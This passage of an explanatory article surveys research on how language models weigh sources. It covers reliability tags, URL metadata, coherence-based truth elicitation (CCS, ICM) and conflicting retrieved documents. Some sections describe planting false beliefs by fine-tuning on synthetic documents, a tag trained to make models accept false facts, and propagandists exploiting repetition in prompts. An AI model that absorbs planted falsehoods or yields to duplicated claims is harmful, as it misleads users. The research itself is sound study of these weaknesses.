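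The researchers then made the tags less dependable. When each tag introduced correct definitions half the time, the model treated the tags the same. It distinguished between them more as one became more reliable and the other less so. When the more reliable tag was right 95% of the time, the tags influenced the model more than the evidence about an individual alias, which came from questions and answers in its training data. When asked which person an alias referred to, the model was more likely to use a definition contradicted by that evidence if it had the usually reliable tag than a correct definition with the usually unreliable tag.

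In a model trained on real sources, trust in a source's name or writing style could lend credibility to a page like the CDC's revised one on autism. A correct claim on a disreputable site might have little effect on the model, even if other documents supported it.

The effect appeared in several other settings:

- It first became noticeable in Pythia models with about 1 billion parameters and was stronger in larger ones.
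- It also appeared in GPT-Neo, LLaMA-2-7B and T5-3B, and with questions about films and books.
- A small model trained from scratch on number puzzles showed a weak version, so pretraining on ordinary text isn't necessary.
- An image classifier also learned more from examples that carried the reliable marker, in this case a pattern of pixels.

On direct questions about who an alias referred to, the effect appeared only when the person's name came last in the definition. Models that learn "A is B" often can't answer questions that require "B is A", so definitions that put the name before the alias were little help in answering these questions.

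### The unfamiliar third tag

The second stage also included definitions with a third tag that the model had never seen. On the direct questions, the model learned more from these definitions than from those with the reliable tag, the opposite of what should have happened if the first stage had taught it to trust the reliable tag.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues don't know why. The first stage may have made the model less responsive to both familiar tags, especially the unreliable one. In that case, the model learned to discount a bad source more clearly than it learned to favour a good one. When the researchers combined both stages into one training run, the reliable tag did better than the new one, so the anomaly may depend on the order of training.

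### How a tag could change what a model learns

One of the two mechanisms Krasheninnikov and colleagues considered involves the gradient, a list of numbers that shows how adjusting each of the model's parameters would change the loss. Training uses the gradient to choose the next adjustment. If a definition and a related question have similar gradients, an adjustment that helps the model predict the definition will also help it answer the question.

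Researchers can measure this similarity with the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, d for the definition and q for the question:

cosine similarity = (d · q) / (|d| × |q|)

For example, a model might have only two parameters. If d is (3, 4) and q is (4, 3), the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96, so learning the definition also improves the answer. If q is instead (4, −3), the similarity is 0, and the model can learn the definition without getting better at answering the question.

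During the first stage, before the model had trained on any of the new definitions, the researchers compared the gradients of the definitions with those of their questions. The gradients were more similar for definitions with the reliable tag than for those with the unreliable tag. The first stage had therefore changed the model so that training on definitions with the reliable tag would affect its answers more.

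It is less clear why the gradients aligned. Theoretical work suggests that training on small batches of examples favours parameters for which different batches have similar gradients, and that this tendency weakens as batches grow. The effect of the tags did weaken with larger batches and practically vanished when the model processed all the examples at once. But the model also performed worse overall with large batches, so this result doesn't establish the cause.

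The other mechanism is selective retrieval. A model might store definitions from the two tags slightly differently and learn to retrieve only the reliable ones when answering. To test this, the researchers trained a linear probe on the model's activations from questions about aliases. The probe couldn't tell which tag had introduced an alias when definitions had the usual order of tag, alias and name, but it could when the alias came before the tag.

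The tags had an effect with the usual order, so the model probably doesn't look up the tag before deciding whether to use a definition. It might still retrieve something useful for reliable definitions and noise for the others, but it is unclear why a probe would then fail to detect the difference.

A more intuitive description of the result is that the model learns that one tag means "is" and the other "is not". The researchers also tried using those words as the tags and skipping the first stage. The model learned more from "is" than from "is not" when asked who an alias referred to, but not when asked about facts such as the country the person had lived in. So even a plain English negation had a limited effect on what the model learned from a definition.

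### Web addresses in pretraining

Developers can also introduce source cues in pretraining, by placing each document's web address, or another label, before its text.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested a simple version of this on synthetic data. They measured how much factual information a model stores relative to its size, or its knowledge capacity. Seven-eighths of the training data was junk, so showing the model each useful fact 100 times took eight times as long as it would have without the junk. The model still stored much less of the useful information when the junk also looked like facts.

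Junk data reduced how much knowledge the model stored, but adding a special token to the useful documents, similar to a domain name such as wikipedia.org, partly offset this. With the token and 300 exposures to each fact, the model stored as much as it had with 100 exposures and no junk. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest adding domain names to all pretraining documents, because models can detect which domains are rich in knowledge and learn more from them.

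Krasheninnikov and colleagues point out that the documents described as "rich in knowledge" differed from the junk in how often their subjects came up, not in whether other text agreed with them. A website that repeated one false health claim on hundreds of pages could count as rich in knowledge by this standard.

Several groups have since tested labels on ordinary web text. The idea dates back at least to CTRL (2019), a model whose training documents began with codes that included their source domains. Users could enter a code to choose the kind of text the model produced. Gao and colleagues (*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, 2025) instead used full web addresses, which take no extra work to collect and carry more information than domain names. They put the addresses before documents for the first 90% of training and left them out for the last 10%, so that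 the finished model would also work without them.

*URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) compared web addresses with two other document labels, the educational-value score from FineWeb-Edu and a combination of topic and format (such as a tutorial about health) with 576 possible values. When the address was added, the model's perplexity on its training text fell faster, meaning it learned to predict the next token in that text more quickly.

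As in the earlier vaccine example, knowing the source helps a model predict the text whether or not the source is reliable. The faster fall in perplexity therefore isn't evidence that the model learned more from accurate websites.

*Beyond URLs* (2025) measured performance on later tasks as well as training speed:

| Label added to each document | Tokens needed to match a model trained on 100 billion without labels |
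|---|---|
| Web address, before the text | 60 billion |
| Fine-grained quality score, before the text | 60 billion |
| Coarse quality score or coarse topic label, before the text | No noticeable saving |
| Fine-grained topic label or coarse quality score, after the text | 80 billion |

A detailed enough quality score worked as well as a web address, even though it contains no name or address, so the benefit doesn't seem to require identifying who produced a document. Labels placed after the text also helped, although they couldn't have influenced how the model processed the words before them. Learning to predict these labels may have led the model to recognise different kinds of text.

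None of these results shows which claim a model repeats when two websites disagree. A model could use addresses to learn more from careful websites or to imitate every website more accurately. Researchers could test this by pretraining models on labelled websites that make conflicting claims, then asking about those claims without giving an address.

### Text that comes with a warning

If a meaningless tag can reduce how much a model learns from a statement, we might expect a clear warning that the statement is false to do the same. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested this with much longer texts. For each false claim, they generated 40,000 documents, including news articles, textbooks and academic papers, that treated it as established fact. They mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on the result, usually one claim at a time.

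The 24 claims ranged from the plausible, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson rejecting a move to the LIV Golf league in 2022, to those that contradict basic science, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. The researchers measured belief by checking whether the model's answers fitted the false claim. They also gave it tasks in which the claim mattered only indirectly. For example, a model that had learned that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F might have to write code for a smart oven.

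Without warnings, the model usually adopted the plausible claims and used them in other tasks. The researchers then added several kinds of warning or instruction to the training text and removed them before testing:

| What the training text included | Effect on belief in the false claims |
|---|---|
| A statement that the document was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false | Lower for the most absurd claims, little or no change for the others |
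| The same statement and a list of the false parts | The same pattern |
| A warning in a conversation with a user | The same pattern |
| An instruction to pretend that the claim was true, in a document | None for the most absurd claims, weaker belief in others on some tests |
| An instruction to pretend that the claim was true, in a conversation | No belief in any kind of claim |

The model could understand the warnings. When the researchers asked it directly whether the documents were trustworthy, it easily identified them as false. But during training, it either didn't apply this ability or learned the claims anyway.

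The instruction to pretend worked better, perhaps because it gave the model a role to play. Slocum and colleagues suggest that training then changed how the model behaves in that role without changing its ordinary answers. They didn't test this explanation directly. The difference between documents and conversations suggests that the instruction has to make the model take on the role, not just mention pretence.

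The contrast with the random tags may come from what else the models learned. In the experiment with aliases, the questions and answers repeatedly contradicted definitions with the unreliable tag, so trusting those definitions made the model's predictions worse. The warnings at the top of documents were not backed by such contradictions. Each was followed by hundreds of words that presented the claim as fact, and the model lowered its loss by predicting those words. The two experiments also differ in model size, amount of text and other ways, so they can't confirm this explanation.

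Slocum and colleagues also tested whether a source's apparent standing affected how often the model adopted its claims. They attributed the claims to well-known people and institutions in one version of the documents, and used fictional ones or removed all affiliations in others. The model adopted the claims about equally often in each case. Replacing technical language with everyday language reduced belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so the cause is uncertain. Whether the documents stated the claim clearly and were consistent with the full false story mattered much more.

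A difference between the two experiments might explain why this result seems to conflict with the preference for newspapers over novels. The biographies gave each style equal space in the same training run, so a slight advantage could decide which version the model favoured. The 40,000 documents all supported the same side, so an impressive name might add almost nothing to thousands of repetitions, even if it could make a difference between evenly matched versions.

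The model's earlier training did more to prevent it from adopting false claims. The probability it assigned to a false claim before fine-tuning predicted fairly well whether it would adopt the claim, accounting for about 60% of the variation between claims on most tests. Earlier training protects a model against claims that contradict well-known facts, but not against plausible falsehoods about obscure subjects, which its earlier training text barely covered.

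Developers can also train a label to have the opposite effect. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes fine-tuning a model on synthetic documents about many false facts, each document preceded by its fact inside a special tag. The aim was to make the model accept any new false fact placed inside the tag in a prompt. On some tests, this worked nearly as well as fine-tuning the model on each fact separately, but on others it fell short. The rate of belief kept rising as the researchers added more training facts. In the training data, the text after the tag always agreed with the fact inside it, even though that fact was false.

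## When consistency points to truth, and when it does not

Li and colleagues' models learned to favour newspapers that other texts agreed with, and truth-discovery algorithms rank sources similarly. Both methods can find accurate sources only if agreement is evidence of truth, and a short calculation shows when it is.

### What agreement between two sources is worth

Suppose a question has k possible answers, all equally likely at the outset, and only one is true. Two sources answer independently. Each is right with probability r, and a source that is wrong is equally likely to give any of the k − 1 false answers.

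1. Both sources are right with probability r².
2. Each gives a particular false answer with probability (1 − r)/(k − 1), so both give it with probability (1 − r)²/(k − 1)².
3. They could agree on any of k − 1 false answers, so they agree on a false one with probability (1 − r)²/(k − 1).
4. Dividing r² by the total probability of agreement gives the chance that an agreed answer is true:

P(true | agreement) = r² / (r² + (1 − r)²/(k − 1))

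If two independent sources are each right 60% of the time, agreement on a yes-or-no question raises the chance that their answer is right to 69%. With 11 possible answers, it rises to 96%, because two wrong sources would also have to give the same one of ten false answers.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If one source copied the other, their agreement adds no evidence and the chance stays at 60%. Errors may also cluster on a popular misconception instead of scattering.

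| Two sources, each right 60% of the time, agree | Chance that the agreed answer is true |
|---|---|
| 2 possible answers, independent sources | 69% |
| 11 possible answers, independent sources | 96% |
| 11 answers, but half of all errors are the same misconception | 89% |
| 11 answers, but all errors are the same misconception | 69% |
| 11 answers, and one source copies the other half of the time | 70% |
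| One source always copies the other | 60% |

The sources must also be more accurate than chance. If they guess at random, r equals 1/k and the formula gives 1/k again, so their agreement is no evidence that the answer is right. On a yes-or-no question, two sources that are each right 40% of the time are right 31% of the time when they agree.

Philosophers have debated the more general question of whether claims become more credible because they fit together. Erik Olsson's *Against Coherence* (2005) argues that coherence does not make claims more credible unless the sources have some initial credibility and report independently. Olsson also proved, as did Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), that no measure of coherence can guarantee that the more coherent of two sets of claims is the more probable one, even when the sources are independent and equally reliable.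 One reason is that a coherent story may have been very unlikely to begin with.

Internal consistency is usually weaker evidence than agreement between sources, because a single author can make all the claims fit together. For example, a website can consistently trace every illness to the same imaginary toxin. Inconsistency is more informative, since two claims that contradict each other can't both be true.

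### Scattered errors and shared errors in training

The formula suggests that a model might learn the truth from unreliable text if the errors are scattered, but not if they follow a common rule. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) tested this by training small models from scratch on mathematics.

The experiment was based on the idea that predicting text well is equivalent to compressing it. A model can produce every correct answer from one correct rule, but it has to memorise random errors one by one. A consistent false rule can be just as compact as the correct one, so compression would not favour the correct rule.

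The main corpus contained 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. For example, 3(2x + 5) − 4x simplifies to 2x + 15. In the random version of the corpus, the wrong solution might contain an arbitrary slip that leads to 2x + 11. In the coherent version, the wrong solutions to all problems of a given type followed the same false rule. If that rule was a(b + c) = ab + c, the wrong answer would be 2x + 5.

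Researchers usually test whether a model prefers correct answers by comparing the probabilities it gives to the correct answer and to one wrong answer. Krestnikov points out that this is misleading when errors can take many forms. Suppose half of the solutions in a model's training data were correct, and the model, having no preference, gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5. If there are ten plausible errors and it can't predict which will appear, it gives each a probability of 0.05. The correct answer is then ten times as probable as any single error and wins every comparison, even though the wrong answers together also have a probability of 0.5.

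The aggregate share avoids this by counting all the errors that the corpus generator could have produced:

aggregate share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + P(error 1) + P(error 2) + …)

In the example, this is 0.5 / (0.5 + 10 × 0.05), or 50%. A model that only reproduces the frequencies in its training data will score 50% no matter how many errors are possible.

| Model size (parameters) | Random errors: comparisons won by the correct answer | Random errors: aggregate share | Coherent errors: aggregate share |
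|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 48.8% |

At 86 million parameters, the model favoured correct answers over random errors, but much less than the pairwise comparisons suggest. A second corpus with a different generator gave almost the same share, 59.4%. The model had no preference between correct answers and answers that followed the coherent rule. The scores were slightly below 50% mostly because the false solutions were a little shorter, and shorter texts tend to be more probable. Among solutions of equal length, the largest model scored 49.3%.

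The smaller models' low scores on random errors don't mean that they preferred falsehoods, and could hide a weak preference for truth. Small models spread some probability over answers they have never seen, which lowers the aggregate share. In a related test, a model with 3.5 million parameters scored only 64% even after training on a corpus with no errors.

Krestnikov also altered Wikipedia paragraphs by replacing names consistently, for instance changing every "France" to "Japan". Models trained on equal amounts of original and altered text favoured the original in 46% to 49% of comparisons, so they didn't filter out this kind of falsehood either. Few of these pairs were equal in length, which makes the result less precise.

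### Errors that a model can predict

A further experiment tested whether the model's ability to predict an error matters. It used larger models, with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters. Each problem had a fixed list of about 17 possible false answers, and the experiment varied how one was selected for the corpus. In the "learnable" version, the last digit of one number in the problem determined the error. For example, if a 4 meant "add 3", the answer to 14 × 6 would be 87 instead of 84.

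| How the corpus chose its false answer | Correct answer's aggregate share, across model sizes |
|---|---|
| At random | 54.5–56.8% |
| By one coherent rule (scored against that rule's answer only) | 49.3–50.7% |
| From the last digits of two or three numbers (two smallest models only) | 47.6–49.2% |
| From the last digit of one number | 43.1–44.7% |

The correct answer had an advantage when the errors were unpredictable and lost it when the model could learn to predict them. But a share below 50% doesn't show that the models preferred the false system. In a model with 474 million parameters, the correct answer still had 65% of the probability when compared with only the false answer that the rule selected. The rest of the drop came from other false answers on the list, perhaps because the model had become less confident in its arithmetic. The corpora with random errors and those with learnable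 errors also contained different problems, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled.

In one exception, models favored the correct answer over a consistent error. The error added the same fixed number to the result of the first multiplication in a problem and left the other steps correct. Models favored the correct answer in 62.6% of comparisons at 3.5 million parameters and 55.6% at 86 million. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this exception, so it remains unclear which consistent errors will produce the same result.

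When errors are consistent, a model can easily favour the false answer if it appears more often than the correct one. The smallest model favoured the false answer in 72% of comparisons when the corpus had three consistent errors for every two correct solutions, and in 90% when it had four for every correct solution. Pairwise comparison is fair here because the rule allows only one false answer. Random errors had much less influence. At the same four-to-one ratio, the 86-million-parameter model still gave the correct answer 36% of the probability, compared with 20% if probability had matched frequency.

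An earlier version of the paper made stronger claims, three of which Krestnikov has withdrawn:

- Models do not filter out a false system more strongly the more information it takes to describe it. When the number of false rules increased from one to two, the correct answer's pairwise score jumped from 47% to 79%, but its aggregate share stayed at 48%.
- Coherent errors do not have an advantage over the truth. They appeared to because they were shorter.
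- The preference for truth over random errors does not appear at every model size.

The title still names compression as the cause, but the revised text treats it only as a possible interpretation. The paper is a single-author preprint about small models and mostly artificial mathematics, and it makes no claims about commercial systems. But its results fit the agreement formula. Truth has an advantage when errors differ from one another, and usually loses that advantage when they follow a shared pattern.

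### Finding truth without labels

If true statements fit together in a way that false ones don't, researchers might be able to find out which statements a model represents as true without first labelling any. This would be useful for questions that people can't answer reliably. Collin Burns and colleagues proposed a method of this kind in 2022, called contrast-consistent search (CCS). It trains a linear probe in three steps:

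1. The researchers write two versions of each statement, such as "Is Paris in France? Yes" and "Is Paris in France? No", and record the model's activations for both.
2. They subtract the average "Yes" activations from each "Yes" version and the average "No" activations from each "No" version. Otherwise, the probe could simply detect the last word.
3. They train the probe to give each version a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No", that makes the following loss as small as possible:

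loss = (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its denial. The second term is small when either probability is close to zero, which stops the probe from outputting 0.5 every time. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. Two probabilities of 0.5 give 0.25, and two of 0.9 give 1.45.

Swapping 0.9 and 0.2 leaves the loss unchanged, so the method can divide statements into two groups but can't identify which group is true. In tests, researchers usually try labeling each group as the true one and report the better score.

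Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues raised the more basic objection in 2023 that many features besides truth satisfy the same conditions. Suppose every question comes with the opinion of a character called Alice. A probe that outputs 1 when an answer matches Alice's opinion and 0 when it doesn't has a loss of zero, however often Alice is wrong. The loss rewards any feature that is present in one version of a statement and absent from the other.

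### Making every label predictable from the rest

Internal coherence maximisation (ICM) adds a stronger requirement. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, look for a whole set of labels in which a pretrained model can predict each label from all the others. The score for a set of labels is:

score = α × (sum of log P(label | its statement and all other labelled statements)) − (number of contradictions)

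The constant α sets the weight of predictability relative to the penalty for contradictions, such as labelling two different answers to the same sum as true. Without this penalty, the method could sometimes score highly by giving every statement the same label.

There are far too many possible sets of labels to try them all, so the method searches step by step:

1. It labels a few examples at random, typically eight.
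2. It picks another example, gives it the label that the model considers most probable in light of the others, and repairs any contradictions.
3. It keeps the change if the score improves. It sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, but less often as the search continues.
4. After many rounds, the researchers fine-tune the model on the resulting labels or put them in its prompt as examples.

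Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four statements: that lying is more harmless than honesty, that honesty is more harmless than lying, and a similar pair about cheating on software tests and writing correct code. Labelling honesty and correct code as more harmless produces no contradictions, but neither does reversing every label. The first set of labels scores higher only because the pretrained model assigns it a higher probability, so the method relies on what the model learned from its corpus as well as on consistency.

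The results were much better than those of CCS. The table shows accuracy with Llama 3 models.

| Task | CCS | ICM | Fine-tuning on labels from people or the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a maths problem correct? | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% (benchmark) |
| Is this answer to a TruthfulQA question true? | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% (benchmark) |
| Which of two replies is more helpful and harmless? | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% (people) |

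Much of this improvement may have a simpler explanation. *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (2026) repeats the experiments with example questions that have random labels. Putting these in the prompt closed 53% to 93% of the gap between a model with no examples and one with many correctly labelled examples. Random labels contain no information about which answers are true, so the examples must have helped in another way, perhaps by showing the model the format of the task. However, these simple methods' results didn't hold when the training set grew from about 2,000 to about 30,000 examples, because the extra data improved fine-tuning on correct labels more than it improved the unsupervised methods. With that much data, fine-tuning on correct labels probably teaches a model new things instead of just drawing out what it already learned.

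ICM can't find a concept that isn't prominent in the pretrained model. Wen and colleagues showed this with pairs of poems in which the one that mentioned the sun always counted as better. ICM did no better than guessing, because the model didn't associate mentioning the sun with being a good poem.

The basic method also needs all of its labelled examples to fit in one prompt, so Anthropic warns that it doesn't work with long inputs. Wen and colleagues used a version based on fine-tuning to train a reward model from Claude 4 Sonnet. This reward model, which scores answers during further training, was less accurate on average than one trained on the same number of high-quality human labels. The human labels helped most on some of the hardest tests, including one on mathematics.

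### Features more prominent than truth

ICM did well on standard benchmarks, where truth may be the most prominent difference between the statements. In real text, other differences may be more prominent. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested CCS and several other methods on harder datasets. It didn't test ICM itself, but it included a method that needs less compute and produces similarly accurate labels by repeatedly relabelling examples using the model's earlier labels.

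In one test, the methods had to pick the correct solution to a maths problem from two candidates. The researchers added a distracting feature to one of the two, chosen at random. A character's agreement with the solution reduced most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually reduced it by less than 5 points, and a change of grammatical tense by less than 2. The problems were the same each time, so the size of the drop depended on how prominent the feature was to the model.

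Another test, closer to the problem of choosing reliable sources, used political statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Each statement was labelled for accuracy and political leaning, and the two were uncorrelated. When the prompt asked whether the statements were accurate, nearly all the methods produced labels that matched political leaning better than accuracy. Someone who used these methods to pick out reliable websites might sort them by politics instead.

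The methods were also overconfident about questions with no factual answer. Given a mix of maths solutions and statements of political values, they were about as confident about the values as about the maths. Combining several probes or adding labelled examples from an easier task helped in some tests but didn't reliably solve the problem.

Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures can be hard to notice. People would want to use these methods where they have no correct labels, so they couldn't check whether a probe has found truth or something else.

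### Coherent with what?

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, try to explain why a model can improve without being told any correct answers. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of the probability that a pretrained model gives to the whole set, taking the answers one after another:

coherence = log₂ P(answer 1) + log₂ P(answer 2 | answer 1) + log₂ P(answer 3 | answers 1 and 2) + …

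A set of answers is coherent if each answer helps the model predict the next, so that the model could describe the whole set in few bits. The information about which answers are right therefore comes from pretraining.

Their mathematical guarantee depends on this too. It applies when a developer has some correct answers and chooses a full set of answers that is coherent and fits the known ones. Suppose the developer has 1,000 known answers and wants 95% confidence. If the pretrained model gives the complete set of true answers a probability of 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million, the chosen set will be at least 70% accurate. If the probability is 2⁻²⁰⁰, the guaranteed minimum falls to 10%. The real accuracy may be much higher, but coherence guarantees little when the pretrained model gives the truth a very low probability.

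ICM's score differs from this definition because it is based on predicting each label from all the others, including later ones. Qiu and colleagues mention a similar debate in philosophy about whether beliefs that support each other amount to circular reasoning. A simplified example shows why the difference could matter. Suppose that 1% of texts give conspiracy answers to two questions, always together. Another 72% give the ordinary answer to both, 18% give it only to the first, and 9% give it only to the second. Each conspiracy answer predicts the other perfectly, so their mutual predictability is 1 × 1 = 1. For the ordinary answers, it is only 0.80 × 0.89 = 0.71. Mutual predictability is therefore higher for the conspiracy answers, whereas coherence as Qiu and colleagues define it is higher for the ordinary answers, at 0.72 compared with 0.01.

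In one of their experiments, GPT-5 wrote both honest and deliberately deceptive solutions to difficult maths problems. A much weaker model, with 0.6 billion parameters, gave the deceptive solutions higher probabilities when it evaluated each solution separately. But the honest ones scored higher when the researchers measured how much related solutions helped predict each other. This is encouraging, because the weak model probably couldn't have solved the problems itself. However, the researchers asked GPT-5 for incorrect but convincing solutions, not for solutions built on one shared false rule. Krestnikov's experiments suggest that a shared rule would be harder to detect.

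Searching harder for coherence can also make answers worse. Qiu and colleagues had a model with 1 billion parameters repeatedly revise its answers to 100 school maths problems in light of one another. Its accuracy rose from 25% to 36% on average after 40 rounds. But some runs in early trials collapsed, and the researchers think the search had settled on answers that fitted together well but were often wrong. They reduced the problem by drawing half the new answers without reference to the current ones.

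Mutual predictability can also be measured on free text. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* reports that models with more mutually predictable answers tend to have higher ratings on LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two replies. However, people don't always prefer the more truthful reply. Training models to be more consistent rarely improved other measures of truth-seeking, and none of the training methods first tested on other tasks made models more accurate at forecasting events.

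The same post describes a hypothetical language model in 1543, trained on vast amounts of church writing. Someone asks it whether Copernicus is right that the Earth goes round the Sun. The view that the Sun goes round the Earth would fit with almost everything else in that corpus, so a search for the most coherent answers would probably label it true. To reach the right answer, the model would have to give astronomical observations more weight than the many texts that agree with one another.

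## How trained models weigh the sources they read

A trained model has to weigh sources against each other whenever its prompt contains documents that disagree. This is a smaller version of the problem facing the imaginary model of 1543, which would have had to weigh a few observations against a mass of agreeing text. Documents often disagree in retrieval-augmented generation, where a search tool adds pages related to a user's question to the prompt. Which pages the model relies on depends on what it learned in training and on what the pages contain.

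### Conflicting web pages

In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) collected disputed yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame causes cancer, and searched Google for pages on both sides. They tested five models, including GPT-4, Claude Instant and LLaMA-2 Chat. The final set for LLaMA-2 Chat had 238 questions and 2,208 paragraphs. Newer models have since replaced all five, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

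Each prompt contained a question, one paragraph that supported "yes", one that supported "no", and an instruction to use only the text provided. The researchers tried each paragraph against several opponents, in both orders, and calculated its win-rate:

win-rate = comparisons in which the model gives the paragraph's answer ÷ all comparisons

A paragraph paired with each of five opposing paragraphs, in both orders, appears in ten comparisons. If the model gives that paragraph's answer in seven of them, the paragraph's win-rate is 70%.

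To find out what makes a model's answer follow one paragraph over another, the researchers had another model edit the "yes" paragraphs. Some edits made stylistic changes that tend to make text more credible to people, such as adding scientific references or using a more neutral tone. Others made the paragraph more relevant to the question, for example by adding keywords or an opening sentence saying the text was about that question. As a control, one edit only added "Thanks for reading!" at the end.

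Compared with the control, the changes in style made no difference or lowered the win-rate, while the changes in relevance raised it substantially. Among unedited paragraphs, those closer in meaning to the question also had higher win-rates with every model except GPT-4.

Wan and colleagues conclude that models rely too heavily on relevance and ignore features that people consider important. The evidence for the first point is strong, because a statement that a text is about aspartame adds no information about aspartame. But ignoring an added reference isn't necessarily a mistake, because the models couldn't open the cited work.

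Models also rated how convincing each paragraph was, from 1 to 5. These ratings had little relation to the win-rates, so they did not reliably predict which paragraphs affected the models' answers.

The prompts left out web addresses, publication dates and page headings. A model could respond to a paragraph's style and content, but often couldn't tell whether it came from Reuters or an anonymous blog. The experiment therefore can't show how much a source's name would have mattered.

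### Sources known only by their type

*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) varied the source while keeping the wording the same. Each prompt contained two tables about a fictional person, building, event or similar subject. The tables differed in one fact, such as a date of birth, and the model had to choose between the two versions.

The sources were fictional too. They included government agencies such as a town's "Civil Registry", newspapers such as a town's "Herald", private individuals, and social media users with names like @GrantedMortal7505. The models couldn't have learned anything about these sources' track records, so they could only respond to the type of source each name suggested.

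The researchers tested 13 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) on 7,440 pairs of tables. They measured how much naming the sources changed the probability of an answer:

source preference = P(answer A, with sources named) − P(answer A, without sources)

Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 55% when neither table has a source. If the probability rises to 75% when answer A comes from a government agency and answer B from a social media user, the preference for the agency is 20 percentage points. Subtracting the 55% removes any preference the model already had for the answer itself.

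All 13 models favoured a table with a named source over one marked "No source available". When both tables had sources, government agencies ranked first overall and newspapers second, with private individuals and social media users last. Eleven models favoured both types of institution over both types of individual. They also tended to favour newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers, while a person's age, gender or academic title made little difference.

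The models' explicit judgments matched their behaviour better than in Wan and colleagues' experiment. When Schuster and colleagues asked which of two sources was more credible, the answers favoured the same type of source as the models' choices between tables, and more strongly, in 139 of 195 tests. In 38 tests, however, a model significantly favoured one type of source when choosing between tables and the other when asked directly.

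Nothing in the prompts could settle which table was right, so declining to answer would have been reasonable. But when the researchers added the option "Can't be answered", most models gave it a low probability. The average probability ranged from 0.2% to 59% across models when the tables had no sources, and naming the sources made only a small difference for most models.

The ranking makes sense for a date of birth, which a civil registry is more likely to have right than a stranger online. It would be less helpful where a government agency is wrong, as the CDC is on its revised page about vaccines and autism. Schuster and colleagues acknowledge that no ranking of sources is right in every context.

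### Repetition and agreement

The ranking was also easy to overturn. The researchers took the highest-ranked type of source, a government agency, and set it against social media users who gave a different answer. They presented the users' version in three ways:

| How the social media version appeared | Average change in source preference |
|---|---|
| In one table credited to two users | 6.2 points |
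| In two identical tables, each credited to a different user | 33.9 points |
| In two identical tables, both credited to the same user | 30.0 points |

The number of copies of a table affected the models' preferences much more than the number of people who agreed with it. All the models favoured the social media table over the agency's when it appeared twice, even if both copies came from the same user. They still preferred the agency's table when two users shared a single copy of the social media table.

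This is backwards, because a second independent source should count for more than a repeat of the first. Suppose a government agency is right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question, two users are each right 60% of the time, and all three answer independently. If one user disagrees with the agency, the agency has a 73% chance of being right. If the second user also disagrees, that chance falls to 64%. But if the first user posts the same answer again, the chance should stay at 73%.

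People make a similar mistake, known as the illusory truth effect, in which a repeated statement seems more accurate. Propagandists can exploit this mistake in language models by getting several copies of a claim into the prompt, even if the website it comes from doesn't look official.

Telling models to consider the sources' credibility and disregard repetition reduced the effect, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Developers could remove duplicate documents before the model reads them. Schuster and colleagues warn that this would be harder with real documents than with identical tables, and wrong to do without considering who the sources are. Two pages with the same content may come from one author or from two people who agree.

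### Training a model to discount repetition

Developers can also train a model to consider sources' credibility when it writes an answer, which is called credibility-aware generation. Schuster and colleagues mention work of this kind by Pan and colleagues (2024), but they aim more narrowly to stop repetition from changing a model's existing source preferences.

The method uses two copies of the same model. One, the teacher, stays fixed. The other, the student, learns from pairs of prompts that are identical except that one repeats a table:

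1. The teacher reads the prompt without repetition and gives each answer a probability.
2. The student reads both prompts and gives its own probabilities for each.
3. Training adjusts the student so that its probabilities for both prompts move closer to the teacher's.

The loss is:

loss = 0.2 × D(teacher, student without repetition) + 0.8 × D(teacher, student with repetition)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they move apart. If the teacher gives answer A a probability of p and the student gives it q, then:

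D = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

Suppose the teacher gives the agency's answer a probability of 0.7. The student also gives it 0.7 without repetition, but only 0.4 when the other table appears twice. The first term of the loss is zero and the second is 0.8 × 0.184, or 0.147. If training raises the student's 0.4 to 0.65, the loss falls to about 0.005.

The researchers trained Gemma-3-4B, a model with about 4 billion parameters, on tables credited to newspapers and private individuals. They tested it on two source types that were not in the training data, government agencies and social media users, and added an instruction to consider credibility. The table shows averages over seven training runs, in percentage points.

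| Comparison | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agency or no source | Preference for the agency | 29.6 | 21.5 |
| Government agency or no source | Effect of repetition | 45.9 | 9.6 |
| Government agency or social media user | Preference for the agency | 3.4 | 9.1 |
| Government agency or social media user | Effect of repetition | 33.2 | 7.2 |

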